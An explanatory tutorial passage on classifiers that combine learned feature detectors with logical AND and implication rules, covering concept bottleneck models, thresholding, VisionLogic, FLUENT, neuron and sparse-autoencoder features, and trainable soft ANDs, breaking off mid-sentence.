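# Building and Checking Classifiers That Combine Learned Features with AND and Implication Rules

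## What it means to build rules from learned components

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of birds into species. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which use millions of numerical weights to turn pixels into a label. Reading those weights isn't enough to tell why a network chose a label. One alternative works in two stages. Learned detectors first identify an input's features, such as a yellow bill or a striped wing. Logical rules then use those features to assign a label. For example, a rule might assign any bird with a yellow bill and a striped wing to species A.

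The detectors are usually still neural networks, because no one can write down by hand what a striped wing looks like in pixels. The difference is in the last step. The best-known family of two-stage models is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes as f(g(x)). The function g maps the input x to a list of concepts that people specified in advance, and f computes the label from that list alone. In the paper's bird classifier, f is a weighted sum. Replacing f with a set of logical rules (a rule layer) gives a rule-based classifier over learned components.

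### Components, literals and truth tables

A component is a learned detector whose output, usually a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a feature is present in the input. A component with a human-readable name is called a concept. Textbook logic uses only true and false, so we assume for now that every output is exactly 1 or 0.

Components appear in rules as literals. A literal is either a component (red crown) or its negation (NOT red crown), which is true exactly when the component is false. Joining literals with AND gives a conjunction, which is true only when all its literals are true. OR gives a disjunction, which is true when at least one of its parts is true. An implication, "if P then Q", is false only when P is true and Q is false.

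| P | Q | P AND Q | P OR Q | P implies Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

The bottom half of the last column counts "if P then Q" as true whenever P is false, which looks odd at first. Smith, in *Just a little more on the conditional*, explains why with an example from Tim Button's logic textbook. A sheet of paper has three shapes on it: a grey circle, a circle that is not grey, and a shape that is neither grey nor circular. The claim is that if any shape on the sheet is grey, it is also circular. This is true, since only a grey shape that is not circular could refute it. But a general claim is true only if it holds for each shape, so "if it is grey, it is circular" must also be true of the two shapes that aren't grey.

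"P implies Q" means NOT (P AND NOT Q). The rule "yellow bill implies bill visible" holds over a collection of photographs because no photograph shows a yellow bill without showing a bill. A bird with a black bill is not a counterexample, and neither is a bird with its head behind a leaf, because neither photograph shows a yellow bill.

An implication holds automatically in any collection where its "if" part is never true. If no bird in the photographs has both a hooked bill and a red crown, then "hooked bill AND red crown implies species A" holds, and so does the same rule for species B, even though none of the photographs can be used to test them.

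The truth table also doesn't cover claims about what would have happened. "Had the bill been black, the model would have chosen another species" is not an implication in this sense. Smith counts this limit among the few uncontentious points about conditionals. To settle such a claim about a model, someone has to change the component's value and run f again. Koh and colleagues built their models to allow this kind of intervention.

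### Three directions of "implies"

"Implies" can run in three directions in a model of this kind, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An implication from learned components to a class is a decision rule, and it states a sufficient condition for the class. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) defines a classification rule as a conjunction of tests on the input, followed by a class. The rule fires when the input passes all the tests.

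A discriminative rule runs from components to class. For example, "trunk implies elephant" picks elephants out from other animals but leaves out nearly everything else about them. A characteristic rule runs from class to components and states what all members of the class share, as in "elephant implies heavy, large, gray, big ears, tusks and trunk." These examples come from *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), and the distinction goes back to *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (Michalski, 1983).

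A component implication links one component to another and does not involve a class. For example, "yellow bill implies bill visible" holds for both canaries and gulls, so it cannot classify anything on its own.

| Direction | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| components to class | yellow bill AND striped wing implies species A | a bird with both features from another species |
| class to components | species A implies striped wing | a bird of species A with a plain wing |
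| component to component | yellow bill implies bill visible | a photograph with "yellow bill" true and "bill visible" false |

A classification rule runs from features to class, however many conditions it lists. On a standard data set of mushrooms, one learned rule is "foul odor implies poisonous", and it covers 2,160 mushrooms, all of them poisonous. Another lists five conditions (white veil, close gill spacing, no bruises, a single ring, a silky stalk above the ring) and covers 2,192, again all poisonous. Fürnkranz and colleagues find longer rules like this more convincing because they resemble a description of the class. But the second rule doesn't establish that poisonous mushrooms in general have white veils.

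Decision rules are also ambiguous. The rule "yellow bill AND striped wing implies species A" can describe what a model outputs, in which case it is true because a person or a training procedure built the model that way. It can also be read as a claim about birds, which may well be false. If it is false, the model can apply the rule correctly and still get the species wrong.

### A small bird classifier

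A toy model makes these distinctions concrete. It has five components: yellow bill, hooked bill, bill visible, striped wing and red crown. It has two decision rules:

- Rule 1: yellow bill AND striped wing AND NOT red crown implies species A.
- Rule 2: hooked bill AND striped wing implies species A.

Two component implications go with them:

- yellow bill implies bill visible;
- hooked bill implies bill visible.

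The model predicts species A if and only if at least one rule fires. That "only if" is an extra convention. The two implications by themselves leave open what happens when neither rule fires, and the usual practice in rule learning, which Fürnkranz describes, is to treat every uncovered case as negative. With the convention in place, the whole decision fits into one formula:

A = (yellow bill AND striped wing AND NOT red crown) OR (hooked bill AND striped wing)

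A formula of this shape, an OR of conjunctions, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

| Photograph | Yellow bill | Hooked bill | Bill visible | Striped wing | Red crown | Rule that fires | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | Rule 1 | A |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | none | not A |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | Rule 2 | A |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | none | not A |
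| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | none | not A |

The condition "NOT red crown" applies only to Rule 1, so Rule 2 still assigns photograph 3 to species A. In photograph 5, the bird has turned its head away. It could easily belong to species A, but the convention treats missing evidence as a "no". For the same reason, "NOT red crown" in Rule 1 is true both when the crown is brown and when it is out of sight.

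Five yes-or-no components allow 32 combinations. The component implications rule out the 12 that have a yellow or hooked bill but no visible bill. In the remaining 20, the bill is visible whenever A is predicted, even though neither decision rule includes visibility.

The components resemble those in CUB, the standard data set for concept bottleneck models. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labeled for 312 attributes and for whether each of 15 body parts is visible. Even a rule as simple as "yellow bill implies bill visible" can fail on such data. Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have the same attribute labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the original and species-level labels in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on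 CUB* and found that they agree on only about 82% of photograph–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because features typical of a species are hidden in the photograph. Under the species-level labels, "yellow bill" means roughly "belongs to a species with yellow bills", so it no longer implies that a bill is visible. In the toy model, by contrast, a component always refers to what the photograph shows.

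### How a weighted sum differs

The usual alternative to rules is to give each component a weight and predict species A when the weighted total passes a threshold. For example, the weights could be 2 for yellow bill, 3 for hooked bill, 2 for striped wing, −1 for red crown and 0 for bill visible, with a threshold of 3.5.

A yellow bill and a striped wing add up to 4, so the sum predicts A, as Rule 1 does. A red crown lowers the total to 3, so the sum no longer predicts A. A hooked bill and a striped wing add up to 5, which matches Rule 2. The four components other than visibility have 16 combinations, and the sum agrees with the rules on 14 of them.

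The two exceptions are birds with a yellow, hooked bill and a plain wing. Such a bird scores 2 + 3 = 5 without a red crown and 4 with one, so the sum predicts A in both cases. The bill features make up for the missing stripes, which the rules don't allow because both conjunctions require a striped wing. If the training photographs include no such birds, these mistakes won't produce a training error that would correct the weights.

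With better weights (yellow bill 1, hooked bill 2, striped wing 3, red crown −1) and the same threshold, the sum matches the rules on all 16 combinations. A weighted sum can therefore behave like this particular pair of rules, but a reader has to do the arithmetic to find out, and the match holds only while the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. In two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues tested, f receives raw detector scores, which have no upper limit. Suppose the scores are 4 for hooked bill, −1 for striped wing (a probability of about 27%), and −2 for both yellow bill and red crown. The total is −2 + 8 − 3 + 2 = 5, which is well over the threshold even though the bird probably has no stripes.

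For some rule sets, no choice of weights lets a single sum with a threshold represent the rules correctly. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994), Towell and Shavlik give the example of two rules with the same conclusion, one with conditions 1, 2 and 3 and the other with conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. For the sum to fire for each rule, each rule's weights must add up to at least the threshold, so all seven weights must add up to at least twice the threshold. If the same seven conditions are split into 1, 2, 4, 5 and 3, 6, 7, at least one of these groups must also reach the threshold, so the sum fires for a group that satisfies neither rule. Towell and Shavlik solved this by giving each rule its own unit in the network and combining the units with OR.

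Where a network places its weighted sum also affects whether its nodes correspond to rules. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to tell from a finished tic-tac-toe board whether × had won. A network of only AND and OR nodes recovered the winning lines exactly. An earlier design, in which AND and OR nodes feed a weighted sum, spread the answer over many nodes, none of which was a rule of the game. Tic-tac-toe suits AND and OR nodes because its true rule is an OR of ANDs.

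Compensation can be useful because detectors make mistakes. If the stripe detector misses the stripes on a shadowed wing, both rules fail however clear the rest of the bird is, whereas a sum may still reach the right species. An AND is a good choice when a missing feature should block the conclusion, but not when the feature was just hard to see.

### From expert systems to concept bottlenecks

Rules came first by several decades. The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s wrote if-then rules by hand. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, treats their critical problem as getting knowledge from human experts in a form complete enough for a computer. The proposed solution was to learn rules from examples of the experts' decisions. Ryszard Michalski had devised AQ, an algorithm for learning rules from examples, in the 1960s. *The Multi-Purpose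 Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) reported that a later version learned rules in three medical domains that matched the accuracy of human experts. By Fürnkranz's account, RIPPER, in 1995, was the first rule learner to deal effectively with overfitting, which means fitting rules to errors in the data. These systems worked on attributes that someone had already put in a table, so they didn't have to detect features such as a striped wing in an image.

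Towell and Shavlik translated hand-written rules into a neural network whose units started out as ANDs and ORs, then trained the network on examples. In one test, the network had to recognise promoters, the short DNA sequences that precede genes. The biologists' rules classified none of the 106 examples as promoters, though half were. After training, the network made fewer errors on unseen sequences than six methods that learned from examples alone. Its advantage over an ordinary network was largest with few training examples, when its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower. On a second DNA task with much more data, the ordinary network ended up slightly more accurate.

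Training shifted the weights away from the settings that made each unit a clean AND. Perreault and colleagues write that knowledge could be put into these networks but not extracted again. That may be too strong, since Towell and Shavlik list rule extraction as an optional last step and refer to separate work on it. Still, reading the trained network required an extra procedure, which could introduce its own errors.

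Concept bottleneck models came from work on perception. Systems built in 2009 recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues returned to the idea with modern networks and came close to standard accuracy. Their best bird model had a 19.9% error rate in identifying species, against 17.5% for a standard network. The field then grew quickly. *What's in the Bottle*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), covers 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. The last step in these models is often still linear, so a rule layer departs from the common design.

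### Two claims to test

Supporters of rule layers make two claims for them, and the claims need different evidence.

One claim is that rules are easier to read. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this conventional wisdom in machine learning and complain that many researchers take it for granted. They make it testable by defining one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. By that definition, we can't tell how comprehensible a printed formula is until somebody has tried to use it. Photograph 3 shows how a reader can go wrong with only two rules.

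The other claim is that rules are easier to check. Both rules of the bird classifier contain "striped wing", so reading them is enough to prove that it never predicts species A when that component is false. Larger rule sets need software for such proofs, and if a model was trained with a soft AND (a differentiable substitute for AND), it takes more care to establish what the proof covers. Even a correct proof is only about the component, and the detector that computes it may respond to something other than a striped wing. Saralajew and colleagues trained detectors on species-level labels, gave each one only a small patch of the photograph at a time, and found that the detectors for wing features often relied on the bird's head.

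## Choosing the components and deciding when each counts as present

The toy bird classifier started with five components that gave yes-or-no answers. In practice, a builder has to obtain the detectors. Nearly all of them produce a number on a continuous scale, so the builder also has to decide how large that number must be for "yellow bill" to count as true.

Knab and colleagues distinguish a concept's meaning (its semantics) from how the model detects it in the data (its grounding). A builder who trains detectors on labeled examples starts with the meaning. With the other common sources, the builder starts with a detector whose meaning still has to be worked out. These sources are prototypical parts (small image patches that serve as templates), single units of a trained network, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the first one's activations from a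 few active features at a time.

| Source | Where the number comes from | Cost | What the builder can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | a classifier trained for each concept | labeled examples of every concept | a name chosen in advance and an error rate that can be measured |
| Prototypical parts | similarity to the closest patch in the image | class labels and a special training procedure | a real training patch to look at |
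| Single units | the unit's own activation | no extra training, but someone must find out what the unit detects | a quantity the network itself computes |
| Sparse autoencoder | a feature's activation after a cutoff | training a second network, then naming its features | an approximate copy of the activations, built from few features |

### Detectors trained from labels

A label-trained detector is often a small classifier on top of a pretrained image network. The network turns a photograph into a list of numbers. The detector takes a weighted sum of these numbers and uses an S-shaped function to convert it to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until photographs with the feature score near 1 and the rest score near 0.

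Labeling the examples takes the most effort. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes FLUENT, a system that used 500 positive and 500 negative examples for each concept in its largest synthetic setting, and about 930 to 1,160 examples per concept for bee photographs. Language models and vision-language models can now do much of the labeling, which removes most of the human work but passes the labeling model's mistakes on to the detector.

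Because the component is named before its detector is trained, a builder can count the detector's errors on labeled photographs kept out of training. A low error rate doesn't show that the detector uses the right part of the bird. The detector's score can also carry information about the species beyond whether the component is present, a problem known as leakage.

### Prototypical parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, avoided concept labels by using examples in place of names. Their network, ProtoPNet, learned from CUB with species labels only. It represents a photograph as a 7-by-7 grid of patches and compares each patch with a set of learned prototypes. If d² is the squared distance between a prototype and the closest patch, the component's value is

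score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is near 0 for a distant patch and rises as the distance shrinks. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

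During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. A reader can therefore look at the patch behind any score, but has to guess whether its color, texture or outline produced the match.

ProtoPNet assigns ten prototypes to each species and adds a training penalty when patches from other species come too close to them. The penalty helps the model tell species apart, but it discourages components that species share, such as the "yellow bill" of canaries and gulls. Rules that reuse components across classes would need a version of ProtoPNet without this penalty.

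### Single units of a trained network

A trained network already contains thousands of potential detectors. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. The result, called its activation, can serve as a component's value without further training, but a single neuron may respond to more than one thing.

Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons has to spread the features over shared neurons. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) still give this explanation in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* and present sparse autoencoders as the remedy.

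Evidence from late 2026 is much more favorable to using neurons as components. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) reports on the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the reader includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A high threshold would make it a cleaner component but would miss some cases.

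Cammarata's results on image models are more relevant to birds. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. With a modified architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% were easy to interpret.

A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested expert neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by switching off the weakest 92.2% of their activations, which raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team also gave a judge model a short description of each neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy test for someone choosing components, because the description "birds" would pass even if the neuron responded only to gulls.

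*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is the author of a Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is consistent, but if it were a component in a rule, it would count as present for two unrelated subjects. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show whether neurons make good detectors.

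In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. On this task, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

Readable neurons also don't guarantee a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token (a small unit of text) to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The study didn't test the 90% estimate, but it suggests that a rule layer with a few dozen literals can't reproduce everything a large language model does with its neurons.

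### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so by this measure neurons need no decomposition. A sparse autoencoder is still the natural choice when the neurons being used mix several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a score, which is a weighted sum of the original network's activations plus a constant. The common ReLU version sets negative scores to zero, so a feature counts as present when its score is above zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activations and penalizes total feature activation, which keeps most features off. The Top-K version keeps only the k highest scores and sets the others to zero.

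The Top-K version can break a rule even when every feature in the rule scores well above zero. Suppose k is 2 and a photograph scores 3.1 for "yellow bill", 2.4 for "striped wing" and 2.0 for "bill visible". Top-K switches off "bill visible", so the implication from yellow bill to bill visible fails. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this rank interference. Because Top-K leaves at most k features on, a conjunction of more than k un-negated features can never be true.

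Zhang and colleagues worked out when ReLU-type features can match a concept exactly. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a network represents bill length as a single number, with short bills at 1, medium bills at 5 and long bills at 9, no single feature can pick out the medium bills, because any cut that includes 5 also includes 1 or 9. An AND of two features can, with one active above 3 and the other below 7. Picking out the short and long bills but not the medium ones requires an OR, because any AND of features that includes 1 and 9 also includes 5.

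Similarly, in more dimensions, an AND of features can isolate a concept only if no example from outside it lies in the smallest convex region around the concept's own examples. The theorem describes which features could exist, but training may not find them. A trained feature may fire on two unrelated concepts, or fail to fire where a more specific feature fires instead (feature absorption).

### From a number to true or false

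The simplest conversion is a fixed threshold. FLUENT, for example, counts a concept as present when its detector scores at least 0.5. Here are invented activations of the "yellow bill" detector for the five photographs in the toy example, with the other four components left as they were:

| Photograph | Yellow-bill activation | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
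| 1 | 0.62 | Rule 1 | Rule 1 | none |
| 2 | 0.91 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 0.84 | Rule 2 | Rule 2 | Rule 2 |
| 4 | 0.55 | none | none | none |
| 5 | 0.31 | Rule 1 | none | none |

At a threshold of 0.5, the results match the original table. At 0.7, the yellow bill no longer counts as present in photographs 1 and 4. Rule 1 therefore stops firing for photograph 1, and the prediction changes to "not A". The prediction for photograph 4 stays the same because its plain wing had already blocked both rules.

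Lowering the threshold to 0.3 changes the result for photograph 5, in which the bird has turned its head away. Rule 1 now fires, and the model predicts species A. The species might be right, but "yellow bill" is now true while "bill visible" is false, which violates a component implication. A builder who looks only at species accuracy could count the change as an improvement.

A builder can also let training choose the cut points. Learned bins divide a component's range into intervals, such as short, medium and long for bill length, and each interval becomes a separate true-or-false component. A hard cut is difficult to train because moving it slightly usually changes no answer. A common workaround is a steep S-curve,

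1 / (1 + exp(−(a − t) / s)),

where a is the activation, t the cut point and s the width of the transition. With t = 0.5 and s = 0.05, an activation of 0.55 gives 0.73, and training can shift t by small steps. Replacing the curve with a hard cut afterwards turns that 0.73 into 1, so values near a boundary can change the prediction.

### VisionLogic's class-specific thresholds

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, derive thresholds from how a trained image classifier already uses its features. The classifier's last layer is a weighted sum, with one total for each class. For an image that the network assigns to class c, VisionLogic works as follows:

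1. Multiply each feature's activation by its weight for class c to get its contribution.
2. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Add the features one at a time to the totals of all classes, and stop as soon as c is ahead. The features added so far are the selected ones.
4. Across the correctly classified training images of class c, find the lowest activation at which each feature was selected. This is its threshold for class c.

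The result is a predicate, a statement that is true when the activation reaches the threshold. For features selected with negative activations, the comparison is reversed.

Suppose VisionLogic selects "yellow bill" in three training photographs of species A, at activations of 0.88, 0.74 and 0.58. The threshold is the lowest of these, 0.58, so photograph 1 passes with 0.62. Because the threshold is a minimum, a single odd image can lower it. If a fourth training photograph had an activation of 0.30, the threshold would drop to 0.30 and photograph 5 would also pass.

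Geng and colleagues set a separate threshold for each class because one feature can correspond to different things in different classes. In ResNet-50, they found a feature that responds to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. But with separate thresholds, "yellow bill" no longer has a single truth value for each photograph. If the lowest selected activation for species B is 0.80, photograph 1 counts as having a yellow bill under the threshold for species A but not under the one for species B. A component implication would therefore have to hold separately for each class.

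The thresholds carry over well to new images. Geng and colleagues fitted them on ImageNet's training images for four networks and checked them on its 50,000 validation images. There, 98.6–99.5% of the feature selections had a matching predicate, and 97.4–98.9% of those passed the threshold.

### Active features that the decision doesn't need

A feature can pass its threshold without being among the selected ones, and this happens often:

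| Network | Median active features per image | Median selected features per image |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 7 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 9 | 4 |
| Swin-T | 15 | 7 |

In one ConvNeXt class, a predicate was true in 93.0% of the training images, but VisionLogic selected its feature in only 9.3%. Selection stops once the predicted class is ahead, so a feature with a smaller contribution may never be selected. Listing every feature present in an image would therefore overstate what the prediction depends on.

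The selected features are also not a decision rule, because an image can pass all their thresholds without the network choosing the class. Suppose a class needs a total above 10, and two features each have a weight of 1. One training image has activations of 9 and 2, and another has 3 and 8. VisionLogic selects both features in both images and sets the thresholds at 3 and 2. A new image with activations of exactly 3 and 2 makes the conjunction true, but its total is only 5, so the network chooses another class.

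### Testing a component by blurring part of the image

VisionLogic's features come without names, so Geng and colleagues look for the part of the image each one depends on. They start with a true predicate whose feature VisionLogic selected. A heat map shows which areas appear to drive the feature. The program draws boxes around the areas with values of at least 60% of the map's maximum and blurs everything inside them. It then runs the blurred image through the network and compares the new activation with the same threshold.

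If the predicate has become false, the program accepts the blurred region as visual evidence for the feature. If not, it lowers the 60% cutoff in steps of five percentage points, down to 10%, and tests again each time. If the predicate is still true at 10%, the program repeats the search with a different kind of heat map. It assigns no region to a predicate that stays true through every attempt.

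For photograph 1, blurring the bill might lower the "yellow bill" activation from 0.62 to 0.21. That is below the threshold of 0.58, so the program accepts the bill. But blurring some leaves in the background might lower the activation to 0.57. The program would then accept the leaves too, because any drop that takes the activation below the threshold passes the test.

On 100 images per network, the search found a region for 274 of 276 predicates in ViT-B/16 and for 116 of 129 in ResNet-50. The median accepted region covered 24.0% of the image in ViT-B/16 and 46.3% in ResNet-50, and the ResNet-50 figure is much larger than the area a bird's bill would usually cover. Geng and colleagues also tried randomly placed rectangles of about the same area as the guided boxes, and in ResNet-50 these still switched off 105 of the 129 predicates. The heat maps help, but passing the test is weak evidence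 that a feature detects the particular part inside the box. Blurring also produces images unlike those the network trained on, so some predicates may switch off because of the blur. A study with 465 participants suggests that the regions are of some use to people.

### Vocabularies and rules written by experts

In FLUENT, experts supply the concepts and rules instead of having the system discover them, and the system picks the rule that best fits an image. Its bee vocabulary has four concepts: a fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs, pollen on the hind legs, and a green head and thorax. "Fuzzy body AND NOT dense hind-leg hair" implies a bumble bee, while "fuzzy body AND dense hind-leg hair" implies a hairy leg bee. The rule for green metallic sweat bees requires pollen on the hind legs and a green head and thorax, and requires the other two concepts to be absent.

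FLUENT takes into account how often each detector is wrong and also uses the label from a separate image classifier. Suppose the detectors report a fuzzy body and no dense hair, which points to a bumble bee, but the classifier's label is "hairy leg bee". The hair detector misses dense hair 30% of the time and correctly reports its absence 95% of the time. The classifier gives the "hairy leg bee" label to 90% of hairy leg bees and 5% of bumble bees. If dense hair is present in half of all images, the bumble bee rule gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.024, and the hairy leg bee rule gets 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.5, or 0.135. (Both leave out the factor for the fuzzy body, which is the same for each rule.) FLUENT therefore picks the hairy leg bee rule, even though the detector reported no dense hair.

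This makes a single bad threshold less damaging. But the chosen rule no longer follows from the detectors' answers alone, and Mirhaji and colleagues state that it doesn't reconstruct the classifier's reasoning.

FLUENT was tested with 12 pretrained image networks. On synthetic images with 16 concepts and six rules, the best network led to the correct rule 96.7% of the time. Good concept detectors were essential. Two versions of the same network identified the class with over 94% accuracy, but one had a mean concept accuracy of 93.3% and the other 56.9%. The first led to the correct rule in 93.7% of cases and the second in 54.0%.

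The bee results were less encouraging. For all 12 networks, the species group implied by the chosen rule was less accurate than the classifier's own label, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. The comparison may overstate FLUENT's performance, because all 600 test images were also in the data used to estimate the classifier's error rates. Mirhaji and colleagues point out that features in field photographs may be hidden or temporary. For example, a green metallic sweat bee with no pollen on its legs fails the expert's rule for its own group, even if every detector is right.

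## Building an AND that can be trained

The bird classifier's rules were given, but in practice someone has to decide which components each rule contains. Experts wrote the rules for FLUENT's bees. When there are hundreds of components and no expert, the model has to learn which ones to include during training. Neural networks train by gradient descent. For every adjustable number in the model, the training program computes a derivative, which is the rate at which the error changes as that number increases. It then moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

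Like a hard cut, an exact AND gives this procedure no useful derivative. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a photograph scores 0.9 for "yellow bill" and 0.3 for "striped wing". Raising the second score to 0.49 leaves the AND at 0, so the derivative is 0. At 0.5 the output jumps to 1, so the derivative is undefined there. Choosing a rule's members raises the same problem, because "striped wing" is either in Rule 1 or not, and its membership can't change in small steps.

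### Three soft ANDs

A soft AND replaces the jump with a function that changes gradually but still equals AND when all inputs are exactly 0 or 1. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, compared many such functions by their derivatives. Three of them matter most here:

| Soft AND | Formula | Value at 0.9 and 0.8 | Derivative for the 0.9 | Derivative for the 0.8 | Value at 0.7 and 0.7 |
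|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last column shows how turning a trained model into exact rules can change its output. With a threshold of 0.5, two components at 0.7 both count as present, so the exact AND is true. The product and the Łukasiewicz AND are both below 0.5, so they count as false. Only the minimum always agrees with the exact rule, because the smaller of two numbers reaches a threshold exactly when both do.

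The minimum is harder to train. Only the smallest input gets a nonzero derivative, so training adjusts the components of a 20-part rule one at a time. Training can also get stuck. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c), with OR as the maximum and starting values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Gradient steps raise a until it passes 0.5. NOT a is then smaller than a, so the next step lowers a again, and b and c never change. Training solved this formula from 88.8% of random starting points. *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (2025) explains that on formulas built from minimum and maximum, gradient steps amount to a local search over true-or-false assignments, and many steps change the numbers without changing any truth value.

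The Łukasiewicz AND has a derivative of 1 with respect to every input, but only while its output is above 0, which requires the sum of its n inputs to exceed n − 1. Ten inputs at 0.9 each give exactly 0. van Krieken and colleagues proved that the derivative is nonzero for only 1/n! of all possible combinations of input values, or half of them for two inputs and one in 120 for five. One remedy is to remove the floor at 0. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), which learns rules for predicting the next event in a sequence, sums w(p − 1) over the conditions, where p is a condition's truth value and w its weight. The sum is 0 when every selected condition fully holds and negative otherwise. An S-shaped function then maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

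The derivative of the product with respect to each input equals the value of the other input. If both are near 0, both derivatives are tiny, so the gradient is smallest where the rule is furthest from being true. The product also treats components as independent. If the detector outputs 0.9 for "yellow bill", then "yellow bill AND yellow bill" comes to 0.81. "Yellow bill AND bill visible" also gets a lower value than "yellow bill" alone, although a yellow bill implies a visible one. The product is still used, for example in *NeuroSymb-MRG* (2026), which multiplies concept activations to generate radiology reports.

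### Weights that choose the components

These functions assume that the rule's members are already known. To learn the members, a model needs a weight w between 0 and 1 for each component that measures how far the component belongs to the rule. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such weights in the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), with a formula that Payani and Fekri proposed in 2019.

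The formula follows from a condition that every component has to meet if the rule is to fire: either the component isn't in the rule, or it is present. If h is the component's value, this is "NOT w OR h". The OR that goes with the product AND is a + b − ab, and inserting 1 − w and h gives

(1 − w) + h − (1 − w)h = 1 − w(1 − h).

The rule's value is the product of these factors over all components. A weight of 0 makes the factor equal to 1, so the component has no effect. A weight of 1 makes the factor equal to h, as in an ordinary product.

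Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for yellow bill, 0.8 for striped wing and 0.1 for hooked bill, and a half-trained rule gives them weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The factors are 0.91, 0.84 and 0.82, and their product, the rule's value, is about 0.63. If training ends with weights of 1, 1 and 0, the value becomes 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72.

### The vanishing gradient

Every factor is at most 1, and the derivative for one factor is the product of all the others. With 100 components whose factors are all 0.9, it is

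0.9^99 ≈ 0.00003.

Factors of 0.9 are common, since an absent component with a weight of only 0.1 produces one. Early in training, when the weights are random, nearly every candidate component lowers the product a little, including those that will never be in the rule.

Wang and colleagues saw the effect in practice. RRL with the plain product trained well on small data sets but failed on one with 561 features and one with 784. It worked on a data set with 4,714 features because each example had fewer than 30 of them present. Absent features contribute factors of exactly 1 in an OR node, so the OR nodes kept a usable gradient.

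Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which removes the long multiplication. But the logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the result no longer works as a truth value. Undoing the logarithm with an exponential would restore the original product along with its problem. Wang and colleagues instead looked for a function that also maps 0 to 1 and approaches 0 for very negative inputs, but does so more slowly. Their choice was 1/(1 − x). If v is the original product, the new output is

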